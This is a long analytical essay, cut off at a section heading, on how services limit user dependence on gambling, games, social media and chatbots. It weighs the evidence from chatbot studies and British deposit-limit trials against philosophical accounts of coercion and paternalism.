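# Limiting user dependence without coercion: evidence from gambling, gaming and social platforms, and its use for conversational AI

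## What dependence is and the ways services try to limit it

Dependence on a product is a pattern of use that a person finds hard to reduce and that crowds out things they value. Among products that involve no drug, gambling is the oldest and best-studied case. Video games and social media came later, and some people now describe the same problem with conversational AI, which is software that holds open-ended conversations, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. Much of the worry concerns companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which are built or used for an ongoing emotional relationship. Firms and governments have tried to limit dependence with reminders, spending limits, waiting periods, lockouts and bans. They tried most of these on gamblers and gamers first, so much of the evidence on what works comes from products that are quite unlike a chatbot.

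### Heavy use, habit, loss of control

Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a service. Someone who plays online chess for four hours a day, enjoys it, and could drop to one hour if a new job required it is only a heavy user. A habit is an action that a cue sets off with little thought, like opening an app whenever the lift is slow. Loss of control begins when a person tries to cut down and fails. Even that can be fairly harmless, as when someone fails to give up chocolate. Dependence requires both parts of the definition. The person struggles to use less, and the use deprives them of sleep, money, work or company that they would rather have kept.

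Psychiatrists look for much the same things but apply a stricter standard. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, gives three marks of gaming disorder: impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating play despite bad consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's family life, education, work or other functioning, and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months. Hours of play are not among the criteria, and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), in *Gambling and gaming disorder*, states that no specific number of hours marks a gaming problem. It also warns against confusing the disorder, which it calls rare, with frequent or intensive play.

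The WHO's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. In the main American manual, DSM-5-TR, gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction, according to the special report *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?*, and internet gaming disorder is in a section for conditions that need further study. Neither manual has a diagnosis for dependence on social media or on chatbots. Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that social media addiction is not formally recognised at present but may well prove to be a genuine disorder. Psychiatric News reported from a session on the subject that clinicians who treat "problematic" social media use define it by the problems it causes rather than its frequency.

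People may be dependent even where no diagnosis exists, but without one researchers have no agreed test, and this is already a practical problem for chatbots. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but on average they disagreed with the statements in existing scales of chatbot dependence, many of which borrow from clinical ideas of addiction. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The others mostly described delegation. One student relied entirely on AI to pass a math class, and some people couldn't start a project or make a decision without consulting a chatbot first. The 74 used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for everyone else, and their use had grown more,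 but the length of a single session did not distinguish the groups.

That mismatch may arise because the scales miss a real kind of dependence that has little to do with emotion, or because people say "dependent" when they mean that they rely on a useful tool, as they might on a calculator. Each explanation is probably true of some of the 74. A student who knows that they are not learning, is bothered by it, and carries on anyway fits the definition above, but someone who now drafts emails faster does not. Milton and colleagues themselves warn that applying the symptoms of substance use disorder to chatbot use risks treating ordinary behaviour as illness.

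### Do chatbot users become dependent?

The best-known trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

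That last finding does not show that heavy use caused loneliness, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as a bad month, may have caused both. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same trial alongside data from the live service, reports that people who said they were lonely at the start tended to end with worse well-being, so pre-existing differences mattered. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot compare them with people who used none. The trial also lasted four weeks, much less than the 12 months that the WHO normally expects for gaming disorder.

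The data from the live service help show how common emotional use is. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most of the users they sampled behaved in neutral or task-oriented ways. Even among the heaviest users of the voice mode, a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If dependence follows the same distribution, an average across all users will hide it almost completely, and an intervention aimed at all users will mostly reach people who don't need it.

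OpenAI later estimated the size of that small group in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In any one week, it estimated, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.03% of messages contain such signs. The category is meant to identify people who may be attached exclusively to the model at the expense of their real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, which is reasonably close to the "crowding out" half of dependence. Platformer, a technology newsletter, compared OpenAI's percentages with the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT every week. For 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

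OpenAI's 0.15% figure may be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that its detection system must tolerate some false positives, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 150 users in every 100,000 are attached in this way, and that a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 149 real cases and about 999 false ones, so roughly seven flags in eight will be wrong. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector and does not explain whether the 0.15% allows for them. The estimate could also be too low, since a person can depend on a chatbot and never write anything that shows it. Students who delegate all their homework would not be counted. The figure covers only one week, and it does not show how long the attachment lasts or whether the chatbot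 caused it.

The most useful study of duration so far followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adults and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how far they used them for company, and how much they confided in them. All three persisted over the year. People who used the service intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship at the end, including those who had not come for companionship.

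Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between engagement at the start and well-being a year later, but they did find small indirect links. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged at the end, and people who were more engaged at the end had lower well-being. Early engagement one standard deviation above average was linked, through later engagement, to well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. A further analysis tied this difference mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with later engagement and well-being, so they could not establish which came first. For example, people whose friends have moved away might turn to a chatbot and feel worse even if the chatbot hasn't reduced their time with others.

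Dropout was 62.9%. Much of this seems unlikely to bias the results, since most of the original participants had left the recruitment website. Still, people with higher well-being and people who used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to return, and the statistical correction that Zhang and colleagues applied cannot remove unrecorded differences. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the service, so stopping within a year was possible for about a quarter of this group, although the study does not show how hard they found it.

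Stronger causal evidence shows that a chatbot's design can produce attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity by measured amounts to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for four weeks of short weekday conversations. The relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the relationship-avoiding ones.

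Attachment alone falls short of dependence. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that when the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from the app, users' Reddit posts expressed sadness and a sense that a companion had gone for good. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their AI companion more than that of any other technology, and only the loss of a beloved pet ranked higher. Such grief is no more grounds for a diagnosis than grief for a pet. The finding still matters here because cutting people off from a chatbot can itself hurt them.

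Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that some users have developed or are at risk of emotional dependence on chatbots, but they call the evidence on AI companions early and mixed, and some studies find that chatbots relieve loneliness. Their conclusion seems right, but their main figure for prevalence is OpenAI's 0.15%, so the report does not independently confirm that figure. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the research lacks representative samples, suitable comparison groups, and designs that can separate the effects of chatbots from the circumstances people bring to them. Some users are almost certainly dependent, but it is unknown how many there are, or how many of them would be dependent on something else if chatbots did not exist.

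The evidence gap is wider for minors. The Character.AI survey and the British trial recruited only adults, and OpenAI's post does not break its estimate down by age. A nationally representative survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but that figure does not measure dependence.

### The measures, from weakest to strongest

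Services and regulators have fairly few tools for limiting dependence. The table lists them in rough order of how much each one hinders a person who wants to continue.

| Measure | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts about a person's own use or its risks, with nothing else changed | A phone's weekly screen-time report |
| Nudge | A change in how a choice is presented that removes no option and adds no significant cost | A canteen that puts the fruit at eye level |
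| Friction | An added step, delay or effort that leaves the action available | Biscuits kept on a high shelf |
| Default | The setting that applies unless the user changes it | An office printer set to print on both sides |
| Opt-in limit | A cap on time or money that the user chooses to set | A daily spending cap that a customer puts on their own bank card |
| Cooling-off period | A fixed delay before a person can resume use or loosen a limit they have set | A 24-hour wait before the bank raises that cap |
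| Forced break | A short interruption that the service imposes during use | A swimming pool that clears the water for ten minutes every hour |
| Self-exclusion | A user's request to be locked out for a set period, with no way to withdraw it early | A gambler who asks a casino to turn them away for a year |
| Hard cap | A limit set by the service or the state that the user cannot lift at will | A shop that sells each customer at most two packs of painkillers |

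The order is rough, because how a measure is set up can matter more than its category. A default that takes one tap to change is weaker than a ten-minute delay, and a hard cap set far above what anyone spends restrains nobody. The categories also overlap, because an easily changed default is a kind of nudge and a cooling-off period is usually part of an opt-in limit. A measure's strength also doesn't determine whether it is coercive. Self-exclusion is close to the strongest measure on the list, but users request it, whereas a forced break is imposed on them even though it may last only a few minutes.

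### What counts as success

People who say a measure "works" may mean that it improves any of five outcomes. The first is uptake, the share of users who switch a tool on or leave it on, which is the easiest to count. The second is use of the product itself, in minutes or money. The third is total use, which is harder to measure because it includes displacement, meaning use that moves to another account, product or unlicensed supplier instead of stopping. The fourth is harm, such as debts, lost sleep and damaged relationships. The fifth is user satisfaction, meaning whether people are glad, looking back, that the measure was there.

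Success tends to leak away between one of these and the next. Let *u* be the share of users who take up a limit, *m* the minutes per day that each of them cuts from the product, and *d* the fraction of those minutes that moves elsewhere. The average fall in total use across all users is then

*u* × *m* × (1 − *d*).

If 10% of users adopt a tool, each cuts 30 minutes a day, and half of that time moves elsewhere, the average reduction across all users is 1.5 minutes a day. A firm could truthfully announce that people who used its tool cut their time by half an hour, even though the average effect across all its users was close to zero. The half hour may also overstate the tool's effect, because people who volunteer for a limit may have been about to cut down anyway. The better studies therefore assign a measure at random, or at least compare its users with similar people who did not have it.

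Less use does not always mean less harm, either. A gambler who plays for half as long at double the stakes may lose just as much. A chatbot user might cut the ten minutes that helped them rehearse a hard conversation with their sister and keep the two hours that replaced seeing her. A gambler can also avoid serious harm while barely changing their total hours, by stopping before they lose the rent money.

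Satisfaction ratings can help show whether people remain in charge of their own choices, but their value depends heavily on when and how researchers ask. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that participants at first rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same month, separation distress grew, and exposure to the relationship-seeking models increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. A survey after the first session would have favoured the relationship-seeking models, and so would a count of people who intended to come back. To learn whether people endorse their use, researchers have to ask them directly, preferably after the novelty has worn off.

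In most of these industries, the firm that profits from use also runs the tools that limit it, so it matters who does the measuring. The conflict is clearest in gambling. According to WHO's fact sheet *Gambling* (2024), an estimated 1.2% of the world's adults have a gambling disorder, and people who gamble at harmful levels generate around 60% of losses, which are the industry's revenue. An operator whose limits worked perfectly on those customers would lose a large part of its income. PAHO considers voluntary limits, self-exclusion and similar tools insufficient on their own to reduce gambling harm across a population, and wants regulation of availability, advertising and products.

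The incentive is less clear-cut for chatbots. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee costs the firm more with every message, so extra minutes don't add profit the way extra bets do. But a subscriber who can't do without the product is unlikely to cancel, and firms that want growth or advertising have reason to value time spent. Zhang and colleagues caution that a product can look successful when judged by time spent and frequency of use, even while it displaces human company.

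OpenAI's safeguards show how much a firm may control. It wrote the definition of emotional reliance, built the detector, trained the model to encourage contact with other people, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the post describing these measures, OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of replies falling short of its emotional-reliance guidelines by about 80%. Outside clinicians who helped check the work judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than an older one in difficult test conversations. Both figures describe the chatbot's replies, which come before any of the outcomes above. The post has no data on how many people took a break when reminded, or on whether users who had become attached to ChatGPT became less attached.

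## When a limit on use is coercive

Even if a limit reduced hours of use, debts and lost sleep, it might still wrong an adult who understood the risks and wanted to carry on. Whether it does depends on what counts as coercion and when paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good, is permissible. Either can occur without the other. A mugger coerces people, but not for their own good, and a canteen that puts the cake behind the fruit is paternalistic without coercing anyone.

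### Threats, offers and blocks

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his account to six conditions. The coercer wants to stop someone from doing something, and tells them that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it. The other person finds this credible and does not do it, partly to avoid the consequence.

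Offers work on people's reasons too, so the account needs a way to tell them from threats. Suppose a casino manager wants a customer to go home. The manager could promise him a free taxi if he leaves now, or could promise to tell his employer about his losses if he stays. Each proposal has two branches, one for staying and one for leaving. The test compares the branch the customer likes less with a baseline, roughly how things would normally have gone for him. With the taxi, the worse branch is staying without a free ride. That is no worse than the baseline, so the proposal is an offer. With the employer, the worse branch is staying and having his employer learn about his losses. That is worse than the baseline, so the proposal is a threat.

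The baseline for telling a threat from an offer is hard to choose. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and most people would call it a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard later treatment, therefore uses a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test requires that the proposal threaten to leave the person worse off than they ought to be, and that they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second requirement excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial.

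Making people worse off than before isn't enough to coerce them. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. A chatbot company that halves its free daily messages is in much the same position, unless it had promised more.

Nozick's account fits threats better than it fits most limits on use. An app that locks at midnight makes no threat that the user could give in to. An older tradition counts this kind of block as coercion. J. R. Lucas wrote in 1966 that force is used on a man who is prevented, despite all his efforts, from doing something he wants to do and could otherwise have done by himself. The older view seems better here, because it would be strange if a government coerced gamblers by fining them for large bets but not by making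 large bets impossible. A limit on use is coercive, then, when a threat or a block makes a person worse off than they are entitled to be and leaves them no reasonable way around it.

By that definition, a reminder is not coercive, because it doesn't threaten or block the user. A forced five-minute break does block the user, but it is usually too minor to call coercive. Hard caps are more plausibly coercive, but whether they are depends almost entirely on what people are entitled to. People who disagree about whether adults have a right to gamble until four in the morning will also disagree about whether a cap is coercive or a condition of the casino's licence. The definition alone therefore can't settle the argument about caps.

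Whether a cap is coercive also depends on who sets it. If one company stops serving a customer at midnight, the customer can still go elsewhere, and companies rarely owe anyone unlimited service. The customer has no legal alternative if the state forbids every company to serve them. This difference is weaker for companion chatbots, because a user who grieves for a lost companion, as some Replika users did, can't get the same one from a competitor.

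### Mill's refusal and the paternalists' replies

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against paternalism. Mill allows society to compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and holds that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may still reason with the person, plead with them or try to persuade them. Mill applies these limits to legal penalties and to what he calls the moral coercion of public opinion, so shaming people out of a habit is not automatically acceptable when no law is involved.

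Mill's best argument is about what an outsider can know, and his example is an unsafe bridge. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But where harm is possible but not certain, Mill holds that only the person himself can judge whether his reasons for running the risk are good enough, so the bystander should warn him and then let him cross. Gambling and chatbots both look like the second case, because most people who use them come to no great harm, and an outsider can't easily see what a late-night conversation is worth to the person having it.

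Mill makes exceptions for a child, for someone delirious, and for someone in a "state of excitement or absorption". The last could cover a gambler in the middle of a losing streak, but also anyone engrossed in a novel, so it can't justify much more than an interruption.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disputes Mill's claim about knowledge. He points out in The New York Review of Books that people are often unrealistically optimistic, and that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the person choosing. But this answers only half of Mill's argument, because an outsider who knows the odds of a harm may still not know how much that person should mind it.

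Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call their position libertarian paternalism. They want institutions to steer people towards better choices while leaving every option open, much as satellite navigation suggests a route that the driver can ignore. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes the aim as making people better off "as judged by themselves", and someone who rejects a nudge may well have good reasons. Sunstein (2024) argues that this criterion gives a clear answer in many cases, including the large class in which people agree that they have a self-control problem. It gives no clear answer when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself changes what they want. The last case is a worry with products that people grow attached to, since using the product can create the wish to keep using it.

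"Asymmetric paternalism" adds a test based on who pays. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, favour measures that greatly help people who are making a mistake and cost everyone else little or nothing. The idea can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of affected people who are making a mistake, *B* the benefit to each of them, and *C* the cost to each of the others. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the measure does more good than harm if

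*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

This condition is hard to meet when *p* is small. Suppose the people who need help are the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who, OpenAI estimates, show signs of heightened attachment. A measure that affected every user would have to help each of those people more than 665 times as much as it harmed each of the others. A reminder that takes one tap to dismiss might meet that threshold if it worked at all, but a one-hour daily cap almost certainly would not. The threshold would be lower for a measure that affected only people in their fifth hour of conversation, if a larger share of them needed help.

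In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercion outright. She argues that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that bans and mandates can help them reach goals they already have. As Sunstein summarises her position, Conly denies that freedom of choice generally overrides other considerations, and asks for a test of costs and benefits. This is a strong challenge to libertarian paternalists, who accept the same evidence about human error. If a warning is justified because people misjudge a danger, it seems odd to do nothing more when the warning fails and the danger remains. Sunstein partly agrees, and accepts some mandates, such as compulsory seat belts.

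The standard reply is that officials also make mistakes. They may not know enough, powerful private groups may influence them, and what they see as an error may be a taste they don't share. People also learn from their own mistakes. These objections don't rule out every mandate. A seat belt mandate easily passes Conly's test, because a belt can save a life and putting it on is only a moment's inconvenience. We don't yet know whether a hard cap on adults' use of chatbots would pass, because the evidence on both harms and benefits is still thin.

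### Wanting something, and wanting to want it

All of these positions treat a limit as something that other people impose, but many users ask for one. Frankfurt's 1971 paper on freedom of the will helps explain this by separating what a person wants from what they want to want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is content to want it. Withholding the drug frustrates both of them, but it also serves one of the unwilling addict's own aims. People who scroll until two in the morning may differ in the same way, and screen-time records would not show which of them want to stop.

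The economist Thomas Schelling described how people can guard against their own later choices. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) describes a smoker who behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. The "straight" one may be in charge most of the time, but the other needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) distinguishes this from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who expects to want a film tonight normally makes sure that the hotel room has a television, but someone with a self-command problem asks for a room without one because they expect to want the film.

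The usual remedy is to bind oneself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The law gives little help with this because, as Schelling observes, nobody can make a legally binding promise to themselves. Under American law as Schelling described it, a guest could not authorise a weight-loss camp to hold them after they asked to leave. Schelling thought that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, and imagined ways to provide it, such as putting casinos off-limits to people at their own request and circulating their pictures.

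If the person who asked for a limit now wants it lifted, why should anyone side with the earlier self? Schelling reports Elster's proposal to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one. Elster's reason was that usually only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the current episode.

That works for smokers, but planning is not always a sign of good judgement. Schelling's counterexample is anorexia, where a person may control their eating with great determination and do themselves terrible harm. Frankfurt's distinction has a similar weakness, since someone can want to be rid of a harmless desire only because their family despises it. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) raises a more general doubt. Thaler and Sunstein judge choices against a person's own "purified" preferences, but behavioural economists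 have found that people have no stable ranking of alternatives, so there may be no settled true preference for the helper to discover.

Schelling takes the objection further than most critics, using the example of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. Ahab's shipmates hold him down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, and he begs them to stop. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since Ahab would surely thank them later, but then noticed that he was judging the pain without feeling it. He has the same doubt about siding with the self who sets an alarm clock over the self who wants to stay in bed, since he writes only when he is awake. He concludes that both selves can be authentic and that helping one of them means taking sides.

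This defeats anyone who claims to know a stranger's real self, but it is a weaker objection to a limit that the person requested. A casino that refuses a customer at her own request doesn't need a theory of her true self, only good evidence that she made the request freely and understood what it would mean. Schelling's list of dangers suggests what else to check. People may be pressured to "volunteer", as when a judge offers probation on condition of sterilisation. They may later learn something that changes the case, like an ex-smoker who finds out that they are dying anyway and might as well smoke. They may also face an unforeseen emergency. These are good reasons to let commitments expire and to provide a way out that is slow enough for an impulse to pass. Schelling (1984), in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, suggests a rule of this kind, under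 which a person gives notice before a relapse and keeps the right to withdraw it.

### Do nudges bypass reason?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010, in an essay quoted in Collins (2018), *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, that Mill's defenders can be wrong to prefer nudges to bans, even though a nudge leaves every option open. Starting a voluntary pension plan gives workers a new option, but designing the plan around their inertia pushes them towards one option by means other than persuasion. The workers have the same alternatives but less control over their own deliberation.

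Hausman and Welch imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. They think this might threaten liberty, broadly conceived, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law still knows about it and chooses to comply, whereas the viewer never gets to consider the matter. If they are right, the strength of a measure is a poor guide to how well it respects people, because an open ban can leave more of a person's judgement intact than a hidden nudge. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt sets out a further objection, that citizens will struggle to keep nudges under democratic control if they are inconspicuous.

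Sunstein replies in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve freedom of choice and thereby people's capacity for agency. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since Hausman and Welch already grant that the options remain. Sunstein's better reply is that influence is unavoidable, because "No website lacks a design" and any design will steer people somewhere. A video app must either play the next clip automatically or wait for a tap. The point is stronger for commercial products, because their existing design may already steer people towards more use. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer applies the worry about undermined reasoning to nudges for private profit as well as to public policy.

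Every product has some design, but that doesn't justify any particular one. Hausman and Welch accept that some shaping of people's choices is inevitable, but argue that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another. They suggest comparing how distorted a choice would be with and without the nudge. They exempt cooling-off periods, which in their view counteract a bias without pushing people towards either option.

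On balance, their objection holds for concealed steering but mostly fails for steering that people can see. One way to tell whether a measure depends on concealment is to ask if it would still work if the screen explained its purpose. An automatic pause labelled "We stop here so that you can decide whether to continue" probably would, but a chatbot made deliberately duller after an hour, in the hope that users would leave without knowing why, would not.

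### The five autonomy questions

These arguments yield five questions to ask of any limit.

1. Whose goal does the measure serve? Frankfurt's distinction makes this the first thing to ask, because the same lockout can carry out one person's plan and thwart another's. A request from the user is the best evidence. Endorsement afterwards counts for less, since people can come to accept what they have no power to change.
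2. How easily can a person refuse it? Mill and the libertarian paternalists both rely on refusal to protect people whose reasons an outsider can't see. With a binding commitment, the freedom to refuse has to come at the start, because a promise that lapses as soon as temptation arrives is of no use.
3. Is it open about itself? This comes from Hausman and Welch. Users should be able to learn that the measure exists, what it does and who chose it.
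4. Whom does it catch? Here the arithmetic of asymmetric paternalism applies. A measure may be right for the people in trouble and unfair to a much larger number who are not.
5. Are those people competent adults? Mill's principle protects only people who can judge for themselves, so the case for interference is much easier to make for a child.

The first two answers matter most in combination, so the answers should not simply be added up. A measure that is hard to escape may be fine if the person asked for it, and so may an unrequested one that a single tap dismisses. A serious limit that competent adults did not want and cannot refuse is coercive paternalism, and its defenders need an argument like Conly's and evidence strong enough to support it.

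### Monday's request and Friday's demand

Suppose a woman gambles away much of her wages every Friday, when she is paid. One Monday she asks her casino to turn her away that Friday. She is sober, she knows from experience how she will feel on Friday, and nobody has pressured her to ask. On Friday she arrives, says she has changed her mind, and demands to play.

When a gambler asks a casino on Monday to turn her away on Friday, the goal is hers, at least on Monday. She is a competent adult who knows about the arrangement and was free not to request it, though she can't withdraw the request at the door. The arrangement applies to nobody else. The refusal blocks something she now wants, but it doesn't leave her worse off than she is entitled to be, because she gave up her claim to be served on Friday. The casino also does much less than a weight-loss camp that locks its gates, since it only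 declines to serve her and she can walk away.

Suppose a gambler asks a casino on Monday to turn her away on Friday, then on Friday asks to be let in. The casino should refuse, even though she could be right that on Monday she had forgotten how much fun the evening would be. She explicitly asked to be turned away, and she would lose only one evening if refusing her was a mistake, whereas she could lose her rent money if letting her in was. The argument would be weaker for a lifetime ban, because a mistake she made on Monday could bind her long after she had changed.

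Small changes to the story would change this judgment. If her husband had threatened to leave unless she made the request, the request would be much weaker evidence of her own goal. If the casino had picked her out from her betting records without asking, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for her, and she should at least be able to object. If it closed every Friday to protect people like her, it would also turn away customers who enjoy playing for small stakes.

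### Why minors are different

A casino would not need a 13-year-old's request to exclude them from gambling. Mill's principle does not apply to anyone below the age of legal adulthood, because people who still need the care of others "must be protected against their own actions". The law already denies minors some related rights, such as the right to borrow money. The theory of binding oneself also fits children poorly. It assumes that people have enough experience to foresee what they will want later and to judge whether they should have it, and a young child has little ability to do either.

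For minors, the first question is mainly about the child's interests, including those of the adult they will become, and a parent may rightly have the power to refuse. Some restrictions are still unjustified. A limit that doesn't help children restricts them without benefit, and secrecy is as disrespectful to a 16-year-old as to an adult. Age also matters among minors, since a 16-year-old can often judge risks that a 9-year-old can't. Rules for minors can also burden adults, who may have to prove their age to use a service.

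The exception for the incompetent is easy to apply too broadly. In the same passage, Mill used it to defend despotism over peoples he called "barbarians", provided the aim was their improvement. Treating dependent adults as children would be a milder version of the same mistake. Dependence weakens a person's control over one activity, often only while the temptation is there. A gambler who can't leave the table on Friday may be able to decide on Monday what she wants the casino to do.

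## Spending limits and self-exclusion chosen by gamblers in Britain

Gamblers who want to limit their later gambling need someone to enforce that decision. Online gamblers in Britain have two main ways to arrange this. A deposit limit caps how much money they can pay into an account, and self-exclusion locks them out completely. Because gamblers choose both for themselves, neither raises much concern about coercion. The larger doubts are whether these measures reduce gambling and whether the people who lose the most use them.

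### How a deposit limit works

The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, sets out its rules on deposit limits for online operators in *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*.

1. When a customer registers or first pays in money, the site asks them to set a limit. They type an amount into an empty box and choose whether it covers 24 hours, seven days or a month.
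2. The site adds up their deposits. Once the total reaches the limit, it refuses any more until the period restarts.
3. If the customer asks for a lower limit, the site applies it at once.
4. If they ask for a higher one, nothing changes for 24 hours. They must then confirm the request, or the old limit stays.

If a customer sets two limits, the stricter one applies. With limits of £10 a day and £100 a week, for example, they can pay in only £70 a week.

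The rules treat lowering and raising a limit differently because a needless wait does far less harm than a rash bet, which is also why the casino should refuse on Friday. The delay also resembles Schelling's rule of giving notice before a relapse. The second confirmation matters as much as the wait. Without it, a request made at midnight would take effect the next night even if the customer had regretted it by morning.

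A deposit limit doesn't cap losses directly, since people can also gamble with their winnings and money already in the account. The limit is also gross, meaning that it ignores withdrawals. A customer with a £100 limit who pays in £100 and then withdraws £80 has still used the whole limit. Under a "net" limit, they could pay in another £80. Operators used to call both kinds "deposit limits". According to the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026), since 30 September 2026 they may use the term only for the gross kind, which they must offer at least as prominently as any other.

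Under Gambling Commission rules, a spending limit need only cover the customer's account with the operator where they set it. Someone who reaches the limit can open an account with a competitor a few minutes later.

### Lower limits, but not clearly lower deposits

The best evidence on how to design these limits comes from two trials with real customers and real money at bet365, one of Britain's largest online gambling firms. Both were run by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a British government unit.

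The earlier trial, in 2020, studied anchoring, people's tendency to rely on the first number they see even when it is irrelevant. bet365 normally asked customers to pick their limit from a menu that went up to £100,000. The researchers suspected that the large figures led people to choose higher limits. They randomly assigned 45,000 existing customers without a limit to the usual menu, a menu that stopped at £250, or an empty box. Pop-ups and emails then invited all of them to set a limit, and 1,731 (4%) did.

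The customers who saw the short menu set limits an estimated 45% lower than those who saw the usual one, and those who saw the empty box set limits 46% lower. A few very high limits distort the averages, and the mean with the usual menu was £1,601 a day. But the median also fell, from £14.30 a day with the usual menu to £8.30 with the short one and £7.10 with the box, so the effect wasn't confined to the few people who set very high limits.

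The evidence that anyone gambled less is much weaker. Over the next 30 days, people who set a limit using the usual menu deposited an average of £446. The estimated averages were £426 for the short menu and £361 for the empty box, and neither difference from the usual menu was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the box ran from about £279 to £478, so the data are consistent with anything from a cut of more than a third to a small rise. The Behavioural Insights Team reasonably attributes this uncertainty to the small number of people who set limits, but we still can't tell from the trial whether the better screen saved people money.

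Even if the £85 saving is real, 4% of customers each depositing £85 less would lower the average across all customers by only £3.40. Average deposits across all the customers the team analysed, most of whom never set a limit, were slightly higher in the two groups with redesigned screens (£423 for the short menu and £402 for the box) than in the group with the usual menu (£399), but chance could easily produce differences of this size.

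A lower limit may also change nothing because it is still more than the customer would deposit anyway. The median limit among everyone who set one was £8.30 a day, which allows about £250 a month, while the median customer in the whole trial deposited £100. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different groups, but many of these limits probably never stopped a deposit.

People restrained by their limits could remove them, and some did. In the two groups with redesigned screens, between 16% and 19% of limit-setters removed their limit within the month. Across the trial, people who removed a limit had lost an average of £248 over the period, compared with £79 for those who kept it, and had deposited more than twice as much. So the limits tended to last among people who were losing relatively little. They can still be useful to people with modest losses who want help with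 a budget, but a count of active limits will exaggerate how well heavy losers are protected.

### Why so few people set a limit

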